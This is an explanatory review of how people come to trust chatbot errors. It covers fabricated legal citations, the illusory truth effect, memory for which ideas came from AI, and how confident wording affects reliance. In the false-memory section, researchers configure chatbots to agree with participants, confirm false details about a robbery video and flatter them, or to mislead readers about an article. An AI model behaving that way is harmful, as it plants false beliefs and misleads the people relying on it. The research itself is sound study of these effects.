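A lawyer may fail to check that cited cases are real out of carelessness, perhaps with no opinion on the matter, or from a mistaken belief that the check is unnecessary or has already been done. A model that expressed doubt accurately could correct the mistaken belief, but it would do little for a lawyer who wasn't reading its output.

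Outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities had appeared in eight filings. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* recounts that the lawyer who had used AI said she believed the tool was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. She was wrong, and a less confident tone might not have corrected her, since she thought the checking was already done. She would have needed to check the citations even if the tool had been connected to a legal database. UNC Law Library mentions a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

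Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and whose firm had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He presumably knew that AI could be wrong and still didn't read the decisions, even after the warning.

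LoDuca made his mistake because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, not because ChatGPT sounded confident. He testified that it had "never crossed my mind" that the cases were fake.

Most cases don't include enough information to make the distinction. The Georgia appeals court didn't know how the fake cases had got into the divorce order, and the two federal judges didn't report what their staff had believed. The database lists no AI tool for 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers.

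Lawyers who explain themselves have a motive to claim that the software fooled them, because under the legal test Castel applied, someone who sincerely believed the cases were real did not consciously avoid the truth. A complete, dated chat log would be better evidence than a sworn statement written after the judge has threatened sanctions, because it would show whether the lawyer asked about a case before or after citing it in a filing.

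## Repeated statements: experiments on the illusory truth effect

Court records only occasionally show what a user believed, but psychologists can measure belief directly. Since the 1970s they have studied the illusory truth effect, which might help explain why chatbot errors convince people. The experiments end when participants rate how true a statement is, so they are evidence about belief but not about what people go on to publish.

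Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave college students 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and asked how confident they were that each statement was true or false. The statements sounded plausible but were obscure enough that few students would know whether they were true. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. The students became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the others did not change.

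The standard explanation, which Reber and Schwarz put forward in 1999, is processing fluency. A statement takes less effort to read the second time. The reader notices the ease but not its source, and takes this ease as a sign of truth. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people rely on ease whether it comes from a coherent argument, repetition or a colour contrast that makes the text easier to read. This is often reasonable, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one.

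Besides increasing fluency, repetition may tie the ideas in a statement more firmly together in memory, so that they seem to belong together. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) analysed response times and found that when a question was repeated, people read it faster, leaned towards answering "true", and gathered support for that answer more quickly.

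### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It measured the effect with Hedges' g, the difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The uncorrected average was 0.57. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which often happens when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Correcting for this pattern lowered the estimate to 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

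If ratings follow a normal curve, a g of 0.37 means that a repeated statement gets a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time:

Φ(0.37 / √2) ≈ 0.60

Here Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given value. With no effect, the result would be 50%, so repetition shifts the odds but is far from determining the outcome. Even 60% may be too high for a single sentence, because g is larger when a study calculates the standard deviation from each participant's average over many statements, which varies less than single ratings do.

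The results also vary a great deal. If the true effects follow a normal curve around 0.37, about a fifth of them would fall below zero, given the variation that Ye and colleagues estimate. Some of the variation comes from differences in what participants did and what the experimenters told them. Ye and colleagues had some concerns about bias in 139 of the 182 studies, mostly because those studies had no preregistered analysis plan, but the effects they reported did not differ significantly from those in the other studies.

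People may rate a statement as truer without believing it. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that repetition can also raise ratings of how likeable or important something is, and that most studies do not check whether their effect is specific to truth. *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* (Mikell and Powell, 2022) tested whether people draw conclusions from statements they have seen, which would be a sign of real belief. Participants took a true-or-false quiz that included false statements such as "The Tour de France has been held every year since its inception in 1903". Later they rated new statements, including one that the race took place during both world wars.

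People who had seen the first statement gave the second a higher rating. Familiarity with the topic could explain that increase, but not why a true statement's rating fell somewhat when other false statements in the quiz implied that it was false. Oddly, the main test in the same experiment found no illusory truth effect for the quiz statements themselves, perhaps because participants had already judged them once and stuck to their answers. The changes in the ratings of the implied statements suggest that reading a false claim can do more than make it feel familiar, although the effect was small.

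### What people do at the first reading

Ye and colleagues compared the effect across many kinds of experiment. These are the averages for the comparisons that bear most closely on chatbots:

| Condition | Average effect (g) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants first judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 | 78 |
| They first did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 | 213 |
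| They first just read or heard it | 0.47 | 73 |
| It came with a cue that it was true | 0.70 | 33 |
| It came with no cue | 0.43 | 287 |
| It came with a cue that it was false | −0.18 | 40 |
| Experimenters warned at the start that some statements might be false | 0.34 | 163 |
| They gave no such warning | 0.44 | 41 |
| Plain statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |

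The averages do not account for other differences between the studies. When the researchers adjusted for these, the effect was still much smaller when people judged truth at the first reading or when they were given a cue that the statement was false. The difference between warning people and not warning them was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Most people who read a chatbot's answer are probably closer to the second or third row of the table than the first. LoDuca, who signed the filing in *Mata v. Avianca*, checked it for flow and grammar, a task unrelated to judging its truth. Asking "Is this true?" at the outset seems to help, but Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which the benefit faded after about two days.

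The difference between general warnings and cues on particular statements matters for the proposal that models express doubt. A general warning that some statements may be false seems to do little to reduce the effect of repetition. Such a warning resembles the advice about Gemini that translators at the Open Knowledge Association received. A cue attached to a particular false statement did much more. On average, it reversed the effect, so that people rated the repeated statement as less true than a new one.

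The wording and timing of the cue seem to matter too. The *Supplementary Information* reports an average effect of 0.01 when a phrase such as "it is unlikely that" came before the statement at the first reading. The effect was −0.90 when people were told afterwards which statements had been false. With plain "false" labels it was 0.27, which was not distinguishable from zero or from the usual effect. Each figure rests on ten effect sizes or fewer. The equivalent phrase for true statements, "it is certain that", had an effect of only 0.16, so there is no sign here that a confident phrase strengthens the effect of repetition.

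Experimenters can attach these cues accurately because they know which statements are false. A chatbot that could put "it is unlikely that" before all of its errors, and only its errors, could leave them out instead. Realistically, a chatbot would mark some errors and some true statements as doubtful, and these averages are a poor guide to how people would react to that.

### Whether knowledge protects people

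Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition made statements seem truer even when the statements contradicted what participants knew. They called this knowledge neglect and tested two models of it. Early researchers had assumed that repetition affects only people who don't know the answer.

In the fluency-first model, a person who finds a statement easy to read answers "true" and doesn't consult memory. In the knowledge-first model, the person searches memory first and relies on ease only if the search fails. Let *K* be the chance that the search finds the right answer, *F* the chance that ease leads to "true", and *G* the chance of guessing "true" when neither helps. The chance that someone calls a false statement true is then:

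fluency first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

Suppose that repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.3 and that guesses are even, so *G* is 0.5. These invented numbers show where the models part:

| Person and model | Calls a new falsehood true | Calls a repeated falsehood true |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing (*K* = 0), either model | 55% | 65% |
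| Knows the subject well (*K* = 0.9), fluency first | 14.5% | 33.5% |
| Knows the subject well (*K* = 0.9), knowledge first | 5.5% | 6.5% |

Fazio and colleagues' data favoured the fluency-first model. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that those data could not settle the question. A falsehood had counted as "known" if only 60% of people in a separate group recognised it as false, so many participants may not have known it was false. They revised the knowledge-first model, mainly by allowing that people may find it harder to recall what refutes a false statement than what confirms a true one. The revised models did about equally well on seven earlier data sets.

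They then ran an experiment with 198 people that included falsehoods so implausible that almost everybody should reject them. Repetition still raised the number of "true" answers to these, but by less (0.17 standard deviations) than for plausible falsehoods (0.25) or true statements (0.37). The knowledge-first model fitted the results well and the fluency-first model fitted them badly.

In a second experiment, 126 students in Germany read a hint before each statement. For example, a helpful hint for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" was that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not. Helpful hints made the students far more accurate but did not shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than its rival, but this time neither model fit well.

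Other results also suggest that knowledge protects people only partly. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, tested participants' knowledge before the experiment instead of afterwards, which is a cleaner method, and still found the effect. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, found that repetition can make even highly implausible statements seem truer. Wanting to be right may not help much either. In a Vanderbilt University thesis, *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, repetition affected participants who were encouraged to be accurate as much as it affected the others.

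The dispute makes little difference for many chatbot users, because people tend to ask about things they don't know. A student who asks when a bridge opened has no date in memory to compare with the answer, so *K* is zero and the models make the same prediction. The dispute matters more for reviewers, who are supposed to know the subject. If Shechter and Klauer are right, a referee who is certain of a fact is unlikely to be swayed by having read the opposite several times, but one who is only fairly sure may still be.

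### The feeling of having known it already

Repetition can also change what people think they knew. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2024), in *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition*, ran four experiments with 773 participants. People read trivia statements, then saw them again, mixed with new ones, and said whether they had known each one before the experiment. They claimed prior knowledge more often for the repeated statements. They even claimed to have already known that repeated false statements were false, and came up with sources for their supposed knowledge.

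Mistaking a repeated claim for prior knowledge may be a bigger problem for published work than rating it slightly more true. A student who doubts a date may look it up, but she has no reason to check one she believes she learned years ago. She might also forget that it came from a chatbot, a failure of source memory. In *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues (2024) found that people underestimate the illusory truth effect, especially on themselves.

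### When trusting repetition makes sense

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that believing repeated statements is sensible when most sources are honest but sometimes wrong. To use invented numbers, if half of the new claims a person meets are true, and true claims are four times as likely as false ones to turp up again from a separate source, then a claim that does so is 80% likely to be true. Nearly everyone reasons this way when two friends who haven't spoken to each other tell the same story.

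If the argument is right, the habit should weaken where most statements are false. In an experiment with 4,947 people, the effect was indeed much smaller among participants who saw mostly false statements, and most of them showed no effect at all. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, compared studies and found that the share of true statements made no difference to the size of the effect. The two results may be compatible, because people can adjust only if they realise how much of what they are reading is false, and with obscure trivia they usually can't tell. The experiment is better evidence on this point because it deliberately varied the share of true statements, while the studies Ye and colleagues compared also differed in other ways.

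Users of a chatbot that is usually right have good reason to believe what it repeats. However, trust built on its correct answers also makes them more likely to believe its few errors. A more accurate model would better justify that trust without making the remaining errors easier to spot.

When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of his cases was real, the confirmation came from the same model that had fabricated the case. Because the two answers were not independent, the second added almost no evidence, although it might have felt to him like a second opinion.

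### How far this applies to chatbots

Psychologists have also varied how easily readers process a statement, known as its fluency, without repeating it, for example by printing it in colours that are easier or harder to read. A referee in the *Peer Review File* for the meta-analysis notes that colour contrast has a smaller effect than repetition, but adds that nobody can conclude from this that one kind of fluency is stronger, because the experiments did not match how easy the statements felt. Neither method compares well-written sentences with clumsy ones.

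Experiments on the illusory truth effect compare statements people have seen before with statements they haven't, so the effect also cannot explain why a student accepts a wrong date the first time she sees it and copies it at once.

It could still affect her proofreading. She may see 1874 again in the chatbot's summary, her notes and her draft, often in different words, and by the time she proofreads, the date may seem familiar enough to leave alone. Rewording does not appear to weaken the effect. In the meta-analysis, the 16 effect sizes for paraphrased statements averaged 0.63, against 0.36 for identical ones, though the difference was not significant after accounting for other features of the studies.

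In a rough calculation, the invented chatbot offers 50 wrong claims, users accept 70% of them, and reviewers miss 80% of those, so 28 reach print. If users met every claim once more before deciding, and this shifted their judgment by the full 0.37 standard deviations, their acceptance rate would rise from 70% to about 81% and the number of published errors from 28 to about 33. That increase is worth preventing, but halving the model's error rate would have a larger effect, reducing published errors from 28 to 14. The real effect of repetition could well be smaller, since the laboratory shift comes from people who are rating trivia and have no other evidence.

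No published experiment appears to have tested whether people believe a false claim more after a chatbot repeats it to them during a conversation. The closest work concerns propaganda. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT reword false social media posts from two campaigns, one about the 2020 US election and one about COVID-19. They showed 1,200 Americans sets of ten posts. Seven of the ten were copies of one message for some participants and ChatGPT's rewordings of it for others. A control group saw neither.

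Neither the reworded posts nor the identical copies significantly raised belief. On a six-point scale, belief in the exact claim was 0.13 points higher with the reworded posts than in the control group (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.29). With identical copies, the difference was 0.01. The reworded posts raised people's estimates of how much of the public agreed with the campaign's broader claim, but not significantly more than the copies did. In an exploratory analysis, belief in the exact claim rose more among Republicans than among Democrats.

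The experiment had a limited chance of detecting an illusory truth effect. Participants were already sceptical of the claims, and the effect is strongest when people don't know what to think. They also rated the repeated claims separately from new ones, which Dash and colleagues acknowledge may have hidden an effect. The posts were political slogans that many people would already have had opinions about, unlike the opening date of a bridge. The null result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary factual errors.

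Some researchers have used language models as participants. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) ran the same repetition experiment on people and on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, while *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* simulated social media users with newer models. A model's truth ratings may help us understand the model, but they are not evidence about people. The human participants in the 2023 experiment were not reading a chatbot's answers, so their results do not show whether repetition makes people more likely to believe those answers.

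Repetition is more likely to matter after an error reaches print, when many people see it in many places. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that their truth ratings kept rising with repetition. A review by Udry and Barber (2024), *The illusory truth effect*, reports that repetition also makes people more willing to share news headlines. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports that it makes the source of a statement seem more credible. A reader who finds 1874 in an encyclopedia, a travel guide and a chatbot's answer has seen the date three times, even if all three come from one wrong guess.

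## Memory for what the AI wrote: a one-week experiment

A student who thinks she read a date in a book, when it came from a chatbot, may see no reason to check it. Psychologists have studied such mix-ups for decades, and some have recently begun testing people who use chatbots. The evidence all comes from memory experiments, none of which followed a text through to publication.

### How people work out where a memory came from

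Source monitoring is the mental process of deciding where a remembered idea or fact came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) give the usual account of it in *Source Monitoring*. People infer a memory's origin from what it contains, because memories carry no label naming their source. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that it was on the radio.

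People usually make these judgments quickly. In an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell explain that people check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors when two sources are similar, when they were distracted while taking in the information, or when they have to decide in a hurry. All three conditions may well apply to a student working the night before a deadline with six browser tabs open, one of them a chatbot.

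When a memory has few distinctive details, people judge where it came from by how familiar it feels, how easily it comes to mind, and which source seems plausible. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, readers may decide that they saw a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Similarly, a dry fact about a bridge sounds like something from a county history. If the student decides that she must have read it there and adds the footnote from memory, she has made an honest mistake, but the citation will fail verification.

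### Claiming somebody else's idea

People sometimes mistake another person's idea for their own, which psychologists call unconscious plagiarism or cryptomnesia. In the standard test, which Brown and Murphy introduced in 1989, members of a group take turns suggesting solutions to a problem. Later, each tries to list only their own suggestions, but some of those they list are other people's. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

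People are much more likely to mistake someone else's idea for their own after working to improve it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had students in groups of four think of new uses for objects such as a brick. The students then wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, pictured some of the others, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they listed as their own an average of about 1.4 of the other people's ideas they had improved, but only 0.3 of those they had left alone. Picturing an idea had no significant effect.

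Perfect and Stark's explanation is that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as inventing one, and so leaves a similar memory. In their earlier experiments, the effect persisted even when participants were offered money to avoid plagiarism. It also did not depend on whether the partner had claimed to be an expert, which is weak evidence against attributing this error to the source's apparent authority.

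People also misremember their own ideas as someone else's. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, asked people to recall either their own suggestions or their partner's. Participants made more errors when recalling their partner's, by including ideas that had been their own, so source memory errors don't always inflate a person's own contribution.

### The experiment

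In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to writing with a chatbot. Their final sample was 184 adults in the US and UK, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. For each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, participants gave five ideas of a few words each. They then wrote one sentence about each of their 40 ideas.

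For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, participants used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They had to copy its text into the form and could edit it only by deleting parts. For the rest, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting. This produced four combinations, including a chatbot's idea with the participant's own sentence and the participant's own idea with a chatbot's sentence.

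About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. They did not see the original ideas. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether the idea and the wording had come from them or from working with AI, and how sure they were. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about memory.

When the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95% lower than when the participant had done both. In the reverse case they were 86% lower. These figures are easy to misread. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In an invented example, someone who is right 90% of the time has odds of 90 to 10, or 9. Cutting those odds by 95% leaves 0.45, which corresponds to an accuracy of 31%:

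9 × 0.05 = 0.45

0.45 / (1 + 0.45) ≈ 0.31

The actual accuracy figures, which Zindulka and colleagues estimated with a statistical model, are easier to interpret:

| Who supplied what | Idea's source correct | Sentence's source correct | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant did both | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot's idea, participant's sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
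| Participant's idea, chatbot's sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot did both | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

Participants did worst when they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, but their confidence fell by only about five points. In these cases, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These percentages are relative, so a person who got 50% right for ideas would typically have guessed 56%.

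They also said they remembered working on roughly 39% of the unseen sentences about familiar problems, although each of those contained a distinctive invented name.

#### Memory, guessing and the sentence on the screen

An accuracy of 37.7% is worse than tossing a coin, so forgetting alone cannot explain it. To separate memory from guesswork, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a second model. It estimated that participants truly remembered an idea's source 39% of the time when they recognised the item, and that otherwise they guessed "AI" 43% of the time. The chance of correctly crediting a chatbot's idea would then be:

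0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43 ≈ 0.65

This is an average over all the chatbot's ideas. Even someone who had no memory of the source and guessed "AI" at that rate would be right 43% of the time. Something must have pushed participants towards the wrong answer. Most likely, they recognised their own writing in the sentence in front of them and concluded that the idea was theirs too. That would also explain why they did fairly well when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the wording.

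Some of the reported gap may therefore come from how the test presented the material rather than from damage to memory. But the test is realistic for an encyclopedia contributor, who also rereads her own draft a week later without the chatbot's answer beside it.

The results give little support to the idea that polished prose makes people think they wrote it. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that language models' fluency could create an illusion of authorship, but they did not compare smooth text with clumsy text. When participants had forgotten who wrote a sentence, they guessed "AI" 60% of the time, and many said they relied on tone, grammar or length. Polished wording may have helped them recognize AI sentences, a clue they lacked when they had put a chatbot's idea in their own words.

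### From ideas to facts

The experiment tested whether participants remembered who came up with each suggestion, and the suggestions were not facts that could be true or false. Anyone might have thought of using eco-friendly materials to reduce plastic waste, but a student is unlikely to believe that she made up 1874 as the opening date of a bridge. She could still believe that she learned it from a book or in class, much as people in repetition experiments claim to have already known statements they have only just read. Zindulka and colleagues' participants couldn't make that mistake, because they could only name themselves or AI as the source.

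Such an error could harm a reference work if a contributor treated a chatbot's claim as her own knowledge. The experiment observed something close to this for ideas. Each participant had roughly ten ideas in each of the four groups. Leaving aside the items they didn't recognise, the table's percentages imply that they would call about 24 ideas their own, of which the chatbot had supplied about eight:

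10 × (0.623 + 0.207) = 8.3 from the chatbot

10 × (0.924 + 0.640) ≈ 15.6 from the participant

8.3 / (8.3 + 15.6) ≈ 35%

She might then skip a check that she would have made if she had remembered that the claim came from the chatbot. This is plausible, but Zindulka and colleagues did not test it, since their participants had nothing to check. People also skip checks when they remember where a claim came from.

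Remembering that AI wrote a claim may not protect readers from it either. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI. If people give a claim about the same weight whatever its source, forgetting the source will do less harm than it seems.

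A contributor might also declare in good faith that she had not used AI. Participants did something similar each time they answered "on my own" about a chatbot's idea, but they had no editor or judge to answer to. They had also spent more than an hour on a task in which they used a chatbot half the time, and presumably remembered using it. Poor source memory is therefore more likely to cause errors in a detailed statement of which passages came from AI than in a yes-or-no answer about whether AI was used. The yes-or-no answer could still be wrong if the AI was built into a writing tool, or if months had passed.

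Forgetting might explain some of the denials from Wiki Education's students, but false declarations have other causes too. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier work on the "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people didn't feel they owned an AI-written text but still presented themselves as its author.

### False memories after talking to a chatbot

A chatbot can also change people's memories of what they saw or read. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One question mentioned the robbers' car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

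One group answered the questions on a form, and another answered a chatbot that only read them out. The third group's chatbot replied to each answer. The researchers had instructed it to agree with participants and reinforce what they said. If a participant accepted the false detail about the car, the chatbot told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably recorded the car, and praised their attention. The control group went straight to the memory test.

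| Group | False details remembered, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The chatbot's replies seem to have contributed to the false memories, because the chatbot that agreed with participants produced significantly more of them than the one that only asked questions. A confident tone may have played a part, but the replies also repeated the false detail, added new ones and flattered the participant, and the experiment didn't separate these effects. The gap between the agreeing chatbot and the control group shrank from about 26 points to 16 in a week because the control group's memories got worse on their own.

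A later experiment is closer to writing for an encyclopedia. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article to read. Some then read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. Afterwards, participants had to say whether particular points had appeared in the original article (Hedrih, 2026, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*).

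People who had talked to the misleading chatbot wrongly remembered more points as coming from the article than any other group did. A good-faith user could produce a failed verification in the same way, even after reading the source. She might read the county history, discuss it with a chatbot that mentions farmers taking grain over the bridge, and later remember that detail as coming from the book.

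The misleading summary had a weaker effect. The paper's abstract reports that it increased false memories, but according to Hedrih the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Each condition had only 36 people. The test came straight after the conversation, so the experiment did not measure how long the false memories lasted.

In both experiments, the researchers set up the chatbots to mislead people. The results are evidence of what happens when a chatbot introduces or confirms a false detail, but an ordinary chatbot may do so much less often. Participants also couldn't go back to the video or article during the test, but a contributor can usually reopen her source if she thinks to.

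### Records of what the AI supplied

If people can't reliably remember what a chatbot contributed, software could record it for them. Zindulka and colleagues suggest revision histories that mark which passages came from AI, and that teachers or reviewers ask for them along with the finished work. They cite HaLLMark, an existing tool that keeps a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. A press release from the researchers' university, the University of Bayreuth, connects the findings with European Union rules on labelling AI content (*Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

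A record of which claims came from a chatbot could make review more efficient. If a draft contains 40 claims and eight are logged as the chatbot's, a reviewer with time for only eight checks can start with those. The log would not show whether those eight are true, and the other 32 may contain human errors.

Zindulka and colleagues also recommend more consistent workflows, since people remembered sources better when either they or the chatbot had done both parts of the job. Having the chatbot do both would be a bad choice for an encyclopedia, because there would be more chatbot text to check, even though the contributor would remember more accurately that the chatbot had written it.

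Participants had no chat history, so the experiment measured unaided memory and did not test whether a record would help. In a follow-up, people could write short factual articles with a chatbot that makes occasional errors. A week later, they would all get their drafts back, and half would also get a log of the chatbot's contributions. Comparing how many errors each group corrected before submission would show whether a record leads to more checking.

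Logs also capture pasted text better than borrowed ideas. If the student reads the date in the chatbot's answer on her phone and types it into her draft a week later, the revision history will attribute it to her.

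## Confident wording: what users believe about an answer's accuracy

A student who remembers that a date came from a chatbot may still copy it if she thinks the chatbot is probably right. Several research teams have measured how likely people think an AI answer is to be correct, or how much they trust it. Some also varied the answer's wording, length or citations to see which affected these judgments. The experiments provide evidence about what people believe and say they would do. Logs of real conversations add some evidence about behaviour, but neither source shows whether an error reached a published work.

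### The model's confidence and the user's

A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write, so researchers can often work out the probability it gives an answer. Users see only the text, which may sound equally sure whether that probability is 50% or 99%. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's confidence with the user's in experiments with 301 people in the United States. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

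For multiple-choice exam questions, the researchers recorded the probability that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they had GPT-4o answer and then judge whether its answer was true, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

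The researchers scored these estimates on calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If people give 90% confidence to a group of answers and only 60% are right, the error for that group is 0.30. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

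| Whose confidence | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 itself | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| Users, with its usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| Users, with wording matched to its confidence | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 itself | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| Users, with its usual explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| Users, with wording matched to its confidence | 0.225 | 0.652 |
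| GPT-4o itself | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| Users, with its usual explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| Users, with wording matched to its confidence | 0.111 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues scored both the model and its users on calibration and discrimination, and call the differences the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. With the usual explanations, users' discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was only a little better than guessing. On the trivia questions, their calibration error was close to GPT-4o's, but their discrimination was far worse. A student who has time to look up only three dates needs discrimination to decide which three.

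The overconfidence may be partly a product of the study's design. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models did worse than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. A participant who reasonably expected its normal performance would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because the model and the users judged the same answers. All three models are now old, so the figures for the models themselves are weak evidence about current ones.

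### Changing the wording

Steyvers and colleagues first showed people only the models' usual explanations. With no other tone for comparison, they couldn't tell whether a confident tone misled anyone. In a second round, they told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the same answer. People's confidence in the answer rose clearly at each step.

Some of these replies were a single sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". They differed only in how certain they sounded, so they isolate the effect of tone. The longer replies also differed in content, because the researchers had asked the model to explain its doubt and it gave reasons. For example, in a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the unsure version suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions. In a further experiment with 81 people,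 the researchers had the models rewrite their usual explanations to sound more or less sure, which should have kept more of the content the same. The results were similar.

The researchers simulated a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence, but no participant used one. They did this afterwards by keeping only the ratings for which the wording fit. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a fit when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. They picked cut-offs that gave good scores on the same data, which inflates the result. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination was still 0.649, compared with 0.589 for the usual explanations.

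Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, isolated tone more completely by hiding the answer. They recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese, and gave each person 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English. Participants saw each question with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up.

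The researchers combined these choices with a separate test of how often models are wrong when they use strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure":

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strongly worded reply | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Both (the first two rows multiplied) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

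The last row estimates how often someone would rely on a wrong answer when GPT-4o words it strongly. The estimate is rough because the reliance figures come from geography trivia, while the error rates come from exam questions in dozens of subjects.

Trusting strong wording was somewhat reasonable with GPT-4o, which got about 19% of the English exam questions wrong overall but only 11% of those it answered in strong terms. With Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, the figures were 41% and 38%, so strong wording was almost no guide to accuracy. The participants had no way of knowing which kind of model they had.

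The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a Japanese reader may treat "I think" as politeness. A chatbot whose hedges make English readers cautious could therefore fail to warn people who write for the Japanese Wikipedia.

Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain replies, such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatic ones. Models' replies rarely include a statement of confidence unless the user asks for one. An error can therefore be convincing without a word like "definitely", and most of the danger probably comes from sentences with no marker of confidence, such as "The bridge opened in 1874."

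### Not knowing the subject

Both teams chose questions that most participants couldn't answer, so their results describe people who have little besides the wording to judge an answer by. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answers after reading the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

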